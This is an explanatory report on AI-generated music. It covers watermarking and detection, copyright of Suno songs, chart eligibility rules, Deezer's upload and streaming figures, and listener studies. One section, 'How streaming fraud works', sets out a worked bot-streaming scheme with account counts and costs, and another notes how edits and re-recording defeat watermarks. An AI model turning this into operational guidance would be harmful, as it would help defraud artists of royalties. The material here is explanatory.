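When v6 came out, Music Business Worldwide reported that Suno had committed to both watermarking and fingerprinting, but Suno has not published how either works. An audio watermark is a signal, too faint to hear, that a generator adds to its output.

In the simplest kind of watermark, the software nudges each number in the sound up or down, following a secret random pattern. To find the watermark, a detector reverses the sign of every number that the pattern nudged down, then adds up all the numbers. The music mostly cancels out because it is unrelated to the pattern, but the nudges add up.

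Suppose the nudges are 0.5% as large as the music's typical level, and the recording has 48,000 numbers a second. In a ten-second clip, the watermark's total would be about 3.5 times the typical total from chance. In a full minute it would be 8.5 times, which chance would practically never produce.

A generated sample in a hip-hop track is much harder to detect. If the producer mixes it in at a tenth of the track's overall level, the watermark is ten times weaker relative to the rest of the track. The detector then needs a hundred times as much audio to reach the same confidence, which means almost 17 minutes instead of ten seconds. Changing the sample's speed also moves the nudges out of line with the pattern. Better watermarks can survive some of these changes, but no watermark is left if a band re-records the song, because the recording contains no generated sound.

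A fingerprint is a compact description of a recording's features, such as its strongest frequencies at each moment. Making one doesn't change the audio, and a computer can compare it with a database. If Suno stored a fingerprint of every song it made, a distributor could check each upload against the list. That would identify whole Suno songs well, but not songs from a generator that keeps no list.

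Luminate, which supplies Billboard's chart data, hopes to collect such information directly from AI companies as they generate each song. Luminate (2026) said it was "collaborating" with them, but Music Business Worldwide noted that the framework describes the company only as "in discussion" with them.

### Detection software

Software can detect AI-generated music without help from the company that made the generator. In *AI-Generated Music Detection and its Challenges* (2025), Darius Afchar and two colleagues at Deezer ran human recordings through the kind of encoder and decoder that music generators use. The copies contained the same music as the originals, plus traces of the decoder. A network trained to tell the copies from the originals was right 99.8% of the time.

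The detector had therefore learned to recognise the decoder's output rather than who wrote or played the music. This helps it catch generated songs that sound completely human, but the detector could also flag a person's own performance if a studio tool had processed it with a similar decoder.

The Deezer researchers warned against relying on the 99.8% figure. Ordinary edits such as shifting the pitch or adding noise could make the detector fail, and it did not reliably recognise music from decoders missing from its training data. Later work has tried to make detectors more robust. But a company that changes its decoder can change the traces it leaves in the audio, so detectors need new examples whenever a model such as v6 comes out.

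When AI songs are rare, most of the songs that even an accurate detector flags can be human-made. Suppose a detector correctly classifies 99% of both AI-generated and human tracks. If half of 1,000 uploads are AI-generated, as on Deezer's busiest days, it catches 495 of the 500 AI tracks and wrongly flags five human ones. On a chart where only five songs in 1,000 are AI-generated, it catches all or nearly all of them but also flags about ten human songs, so about two-thirds of its flags are wrong.

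Luminate's software first flags suspicious songs, then checks them by matching their audio signatures. Artists can challenge the result. The software starts with heavily streamed music from 2023 or later, and a song without an AI label may still be AI-generated. By August, Luminate had identified thousands of AI-generated items, but its customers could not yet see the labels.

### Who owns a generated song?

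Copyright gives professionals another reason to do some of the work themselves. The US Copyright Office concluded in January 2025 that prompts alone do not make someone the author of what an AI system generates, because they don't give the user enough control over the result. The Office said that trying again with a better prompt doesn't change this, and compared it to rolling the dice again.

Copyright still protects human-made material that remains recognisable in the output, such as uploaded lyrics or a melody. It also protects creative changes to generated material and a creative arrangement of generated parts. A producer who cuts up a generated soul ballad and builds a new track from it may therefore get some protection, but only for their own choices and additions.

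Suno transfers its rights in a song to subscribers on its two paid plans, but doesn't guarantee that there is any copyright to transfer. In Hypebot's *Why AI Song Generators Don’t Grant Copyright* (2026), Hunter Hillman of the software company Daydream blames the product's design, arguing that going straight from a prompt to a finished file leaves no record of human decisions to support a copyright claim. This criticism is reasonable for the basic generator, but much less so for Suno Studio, where a producer can edit and combine separate parts.

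Hillman goes too far when he says Suno "remains the author" of its songs, because a contract can't create a copyright in something with no human author.

### One song under these rules

A songwriter might write lyrics and a melody, sing them into her phone and upload the recording to Suno. She might then ask for a full arrangement with a different singer and release the result under her own name.

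She owns the words and the melody, so anyone else needs a licence to release a version of the song. She probably doesn't own the generated bass line, drums or singing. She can register the composition with the Copyright Office, but she must disclose the generated material and exclude it from her claim. If Suno changed her melody, she can claim only what is still recognisably hers. ASCAP or BMI would accept the song because a person wrote part of it.

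Billboard would admit her recording and might eventually label it. The UK chart has no AI rule that would exclude it. ARIA would reject it because its lead vocal is generated, even though she wrote the song. She could be nominated for a songwriting Grammy, but nobody could be nominated for singing it. Deezer's software would probably label the track as fully AI-generated, since it analyzes the audio, and Bandcamp would ban it. Spotify would have no reason to give her a persona badge.

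If she replaced the generated singer with her own voice, she would own that performance and could compete for a Grammy with it. ARIA would probably still reject the track, because a generated band supplies key instrumental parts. If she then hired musicians to re-record those parts, every organisation in the table would accept it. The song would be the same in all three versions, and she would have used Suno to write the arrangement each time.

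### Do institutions accept assistance more readily?

The table supports the hypothesis that institutions accept AI assistance more readily than full generation. All ten institutions in the table accept at least some AI-assisted music. Four exclude fully AI-generated music, and Deezer makes it harder to find. None treats it more favourably than AI-assisted music.

The result is partly circular, because each organisation decides for itself what counts as assistance. Music that one organisation calls "AI-assisted" may contain too much AI for another, as the songwriter's second version shows. IFPI's test of authorised services and Believe's earlier block on Suno tracks show that record companies can reject even a small amount of AI if they object to the company that supplied it. On Spotify, the artist's identity matters more than how much of the music is AI-generated.

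The pattern mostly favors Shulman, since he was talking about professionals who use Suno "at least a little bit in their workflows". Using Suno for a demo, a backing vocal or a new arrangement that musicians later replay breaks few of these rules. Mason, who also still works as a producer, says AI is "generally always there" in his own pop and R&B sessions. He doesn't sell Suno, which makes him a more independent witness than Shulman. But he counts any use of AI, from a rhyming dictionary to a complete backing track, and he warned that other genres may differ.

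The timing of these changes supports Shulman's claim less well. The Grammys accepted AI assistance in 2023, and ASCAP and BMI did in October 2025, both before the shift he described. Mason had already said in January 2026 that he couldn't remember a recent session without AI. Most of the changes after Shulman's April interview added labels or restrictions, though ARIA's chief executive, Annabelle Herd, said the charts should "keep room" for artists who use AI tools.

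Like Spark's contracts, these rules will make songwriters' openness about AI harder to interpret. If more songwriters disclose AI use in 2027, some will do so because their distributor asked them to on a form.

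## Do people listen to AI songs, or mainly make them?

Suno's users were making about 7 million songs a day in late 2025, according to an investor presentation that Billboard obtained. MBI Deep Dives' *Music's AI Mess* quotes Billboard's estimate that they made as much music every two weeks as Spotify's entire catalogue contained. The typical user was a man aged 25 to 34. Billboard still used the 7 million figure in its 2026 interview with Shulman.

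Very little of this music seems to reach streaming services. By July 2026 Deezer was receiving nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day from all generators. Even if Suno had made all of them, they would be only 1.3% of its daily output. This is partly because Suno makes two versions of each song, so a user who keeps one discards half. Deezer is a reasonable guide to other services because distributors usually send a track to many at once, although an uploader can leave Deezer out.

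### How Deezer gets its numbers

Deezer runs its detection software on the music distributors deliver. In *AI-generated tracks now represent 44% of all new uploaded music* (2026), the upload figure is the number of tracks the software flags in a day, and the stream figure is those tracks' share of all plays. For the fraud figure, Deezer works out how many of those plays came from manipulation, such as bots, instead of listeners.

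The fourth column of this table is calculated from the second and third.

| Date | Fully AI-generated tracks a day | Share of all deliveries | Other tracks a day | Share of streams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 10,000 | 10% | 90,000 | Not given |
| November 2025 | 50,000 | 34% | 97,000 | About 0.5% |
| January 2026 | 60,000 | 39% | 94,000 | Up to 3% |
| April 2026 | 75,000 | 44% | 95,000 | 1–3% |
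| July 2026 | Nearly 90,000 | Over 50% at the June peak | About 90,000 | 1–3% |

Deliveries of other music hardly changed while AI deliveries grew ninefold, so the AI tracks seem to have added to the usual uploads rather than replaced them. But "other" music includes AI-assisted tracks, which Deezer doesn't typically tag. Every producer in Nashville could have started using Suno for demos in 2026 without changing these figures, so they can't be used to test Shulman's claim about professionals.

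Deezer says its software misses about two in 1,000 AI-generated tracks and wrongly flags fewer than one in 10,000 human-made tracks. At July's volumes, that would be about 180 misses and fewer than ten false alarms a day. Unfamiliar generators are a bigger problem, as Deezer's researchers acknowledged, according to Michigan Public (2025). Deezer has since worked on a more general method, but it is still more likely to undercount AI tracks than to overcount them.

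The totals are also hard to reconcile with the daily figures. Deezer tagged over 13.4 million AI tracks in 2025, and *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026) puts the total since January 2025 at over 42 million by August 2026. That leaves nearly 29 million for the first eight months of 2026, but 90,000 tracks a day would add only 22 million. Deezer may have found older tracks when it improved the software.

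### How much of the listening is real?

Fully AI-generated tracks get 10 to 30 of every 1,000 plays on Deezer. If 85% of those plays are fake, only 1.5 to 4.5 come from real people.

This estimate combines a stream share from 2026 with a fraud rate from 2025, and the 85% rate is from the worst month, not an average. Deezer (2026) wrote in January that the rate had reached "up to 85%", "depending on the month", but its April announcement gave 85% in one place without that qualification. If half the plays of AI songs were fake in a typical month, genuine plays of them would make up 5 to 15 of every 1,000 plays on Deezer.

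Apple Music's figures suggest that the lower estimate is more accurate. *Apple Music Introducing 'Made With AI' Labels for AI-Generated Tracks* (Alston, 2026) reports that fully AI-generated music makes up more than a third of the service's monthly uploads but less than 0.5% of listening.

Listening is low partly because Deezer keeps AI-generated tracks out of its recommendations and editorial playlists, so people are less likely to come across them. Comparing uploads with streams also makes AI music look less popular than it is, since the streams include every older song on the service. New human-made tracks by unknown artists get few plays too. A fairer test would compare plays of AI-generated and human-made tracks that unknown artists delivered in the same week. Deezer has published only the AI half of this comparison, which shows that most of the AI tracks it receives are never played.

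Barmack (2026) reported in *Apple Music's Big AI Test* that the platforms are betting the low level of listening to AI songs may not last.

### How streaming fraud works

Fraudsters take money from the shared pot that a streaming service pays out to rights holders. If the pot is $1 million in a month and real listeners play songs 250 million times, each thousand plays earns $4.

A fraudster generates 10,000 songs and uploads them through a distributor under hundreds of invented names. Bots play each song 250 times. An account playing three-minute songs day and night gets through 14,400 a month, so 174 accounts are enough for all 2.5 million plays. At $12 each, the accounts cost about $2,100.

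If the service doesn't notice, it divides the same $1 million among 252.5 million plays. The fraudster gets about $9,900, and everyone else loses just under 1%. A singer who would have earned $4,000 gets $3,960 and has no way of knowing why.

If the fraudster instead played one song 2.5 million times, a hit by an unknown singer would attract attention. A song with 250 plays looks like an amateur's song that a few friends have listened to. Generators are so useful for this fraud because they cheaply supply thousands of different songs, and it doesn't matter if the songs are bad.

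Most fake plays on Deezer, however, go to music that isn't fully AI-generated. Deezer found that 8% of all streams on its service were fraudulent in 2025, or 80 plays in every 1,000. By the figures above, fully AI-generated tracks account for about 9 to 26 of those 80. Some buyers of fake plays may be ordinary musicians, since companies that sell bot plays present them as a way to build a following, according to the UN's intellectual property agency, WIPO.

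Deezer pays no royalties on the fake plays it detects, so the fake plays in its statistics cost other artists nothing on Deezer. Other artists lose money to the fake plays it misses, because it counts those as genuine.

### Can people tell?

The most quoted answer comes from a survey that the polling company Ipsos ran for Deezer in October 2025. Deezer (2025) reported that 9,000 adults in eight countries heard three tracks, two of them AI-generated, and that 97% failed to tell which were which. Deezer did not state the pass mark. If people had to be right about all three tracks, about 12% would have passed by tossing a coin for each one, but only 3% passed.

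Most people were therefore not just guessing. Something about these three tracks seems to have misled them, and other songs could have given a very different result. TechCentral.ie's *Research finds many listeners can’t tell difference between real and AI-generated music* (2025) reports that all three tracks were rock and that the human-made one came from a 1970 album by the British band Juicy Lucy.

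*Echoes of Humanity* (Figueiredo, Martinelli and colleagues, 2025), a smaller experiment with more songs and a better design, paired songs that Suno users had posted on Reddit with human-made songs by independent artists. Each participant heard four pairs, two matched at random and two chosen for their similarity, and the results cover the 308 people who passed an attention check. Listeners who picked one song as the AI-generated one were right 53% of the time for random pairs, which is no better than chance, 66% for similar pairs, and 75% for similar pairs with lyrics.

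Similar pairs may be easier because the listener can concentrate on how the voices sound rather than on differences in style. Participants mentioned vocals most when they explained their answers. In 43% of responses, they answered that both songs were AI-generated, that neither was, or that they couldn't say. If those answers count as failures, listeners identified the AI song in only about a third of all pairs.

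People who had played an instrument for more than ten years were better at spotting AI songs. A producer may therefore notice faults in a Suno track that most of the audience would miss. The songs dated from before March 2025, so songs made with v6 are probably harder to spot.

*Melody or Machine* (2025) asked listeners which of two songs sounded more realistic, then ranked the sources with Elo scores, which chess uses to rank players. Songs from two AI generators, Udio and Riffusion, ranked above human-made ones. Suno songs scored 1,014 in the researchers' own collection but 902 in an existing benchmark. That gap means listeners should pick the first group as more realistic about two times in three, so whether people can tell AI songs from human ones depends a lot on which songs the researchers pick.

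### Do they mind, and do they listen?

In the Ipsos survey, 52% of people felt uncomfortable that they couldn't tell AI music from human-made music, and 80% wanted clear labels on fully AI-generated music. Only 11% thought the charts should treat it like any other music. These answers are evidence of whether listeners approve of AI music, not whether the industry does.

The survey probably makes people look more worried than they usually are, because they took the listening test first. Someone who has just failed to recognize AI music has a new reason to want it labeled. Deezer also sells its detection software to other companies, so it benefits if people want AI music identified.

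People gave inconsistent answers about whether they would choose to listen to AI music. Among the 6,791 respondents who used streaming services, 66% said they would listen to fully AI-generated music at least once, out of curiosity, though that doesn't mean they would become fans. But 40% said they would skip it without listening if they came across it. The two figures add up to 106%, so at least 6% of respondents said both.

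*Dream machine* makes the stronger claim that people in this survey became much less willing to engage with a track once they learned that AI had made it. Deezer's published results contain no such before-and-after comparison. Experiments that did compare labels, such as the one by Stammer and colleagues, found modest or mixed effects on how much people liked the music.

Better evidence of what listeners choose should come soon. In the survey, 45% of streaming users said they would like to filter out fully AI-generated music, and Wendel announced that Deezer would add a switch before the end of 2026 to remove it from search results. Few people change their settings, so probably far fewer than 45% will use it. But those who do will have acted on their opinion, and Deezer could compare what they played before and after turning it on.

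### AI acts on the charts

Some AI-generated songs have found an audience. In November 2025 "Walk My Walk" by Breaking Rust reached number one on Billboard's country digital song chart, DW reported. Breaking Rust's voice, instruments and image are all AI-generated. The Billboard chart counts paid downloads, not streams or radio plays. Few people still buy downloads, so a small number of buyers can put a song at the top, and a number one there is weak evidence of how many country fans listen to the song.

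Xania Monet, an invented singer, has had singles on Billboard's gospel and R&B charts. Telisha Jones, a poet from Mississippi, writes Monet's lyrics and uses Suno to turn them into songs. One song reached an R&B radio chart, which is better evidence than a download chart because radio stations had to choose to play it. Jones signed with the record company Hallwood Media in September 2025, reportedly after offers of up to $3 million. Hallwood had already signed another Suno user, who releases music as imoliver. The deals show that one company expected these acts to make money, and in Jones's case it also got a writer whose words people liked.

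The strongest evidence that people listen to AI songs comes from those that reached a broader chart or stayed on one longer. Fenix Flexin's "Rubberz" reached the Hot 100, which combines streams, radio and sales. Josh Fawaz's version of "Like a Prayer" reached its sixteenth week on an Australian chart, and curiosity alone is unlikely to keep a song there that long. But Fawaz had the advantage of a famous tune, and many of his listeners may not have known that parts of the song were AI-generated.

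One would expect a few hits from so many uploads. If only one in a million of the AI tracks on Deezer became popular, there would still be 42 hits. Chart entries show that people will play an AI-generated song they like, but they rarely find one, according to the streaming figures.

### Making songs as entertainment

Suno says people mostly use it to make personal songs. Writing on 6 August in *How We're Building the Future of Music Responsibly*, Shulman (2026) gave the examples of a lullaby for a child, a song for a partner and a song that preserves a memory. He wrote that such a song may never be released but has "real value to the person who made it".

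He has an obvious interest in this description, but the numbers fit it. Users spent an average of 20 minutes creating songs, according to the investor presentation, and nearly all of those songs stay off streaming services. Making them seems to be fun in itself. In the interview for Sequoia Capital, Sonya Huang recalled a friend, one of Suno's first users on Discord, who was having "far too much fun" there. Phone cameras are a fair comparison, because people value them even though they take billions of photographs that nobody outside the family will ever look at.

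The figure of 7 million songs a day is therefore no better a measure of professional use than Suno's subscriber count. A producer who makes 30 versions of a chorus to find one good idea adds 30 songs to the total, and so does a parent who makes 30 lullabies.

Suno has also tried to separate this hobby from mass production. Its download caps took effect on 3 September 2026, and subscribers have since had to use one of their monthly downloads on a song before selling or releasing it. Suno's *Upcoming Changes FAQ* explains that a song and all its stems count as one download, and that listening and sharing inside Suno remain unlimited. Music Business Worldwide reported that the new terms also forbid users from recording songs as they play or copying them with stream-ripping software.

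The caps make fraud more expensive. The $10 plan allows 20 downloads a month, or 50 cents each, so the fraudster with 10,000 songs would need $5,000 worth of subscriptions, nearly two-thirds of the first month's $7,800 profit. But the same songs could earn money again the next month, and a Premier subscriber can still download without limit through Suno Studio. Deezer's figure of nearly 90,000 tracks a day dates from July, so it can't show whether the caps have worked.

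### What weak listening means for labels

Labels could find these figures reassuring. If real people hardly play AI-generated songs, those songs take little from the royalty pool, and services can deal with most of the other plays by catching fraud. A label that believes this can license its catalogue without much fear of helping a competitor. It would also find it harder to argue in court that AI music is already ruining its market.

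The same figures could make a label less interested in a licence, because it would earn little if it were paid each time somebody streamed an AI-generated song. Warner has avoided that problem by seeking a share of what people pay to make music, which doesn't depend on anybody else playing the result. A company with that kind of contract mainly needs hobbyists to keep subscribing once the novelty wears off.

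Labels also have reason to worry that people will listen to Suno instead of the streaming services that pay them. C.C. Gong of Menlo Ventures, which led Suno's $250 million investment round, wrote on LinkedIn that she had "shifted most of my listening to Suno" because she was tired of Spotify's recommendations. Music Business Worldwide's *An open letter to Suno's Mikey Shulman* called her post a gift to Universal and Sony, because it suggested that Suno replaces those services. One investor's habits prove little, and labels lose no money directly when a subscriber spends less time on Spotify, since the monthly fee stays the same, but they do when the subscriber cancels. Deezer's figures would not show these losses, because someone who leaves for Suno no longer appears in them.
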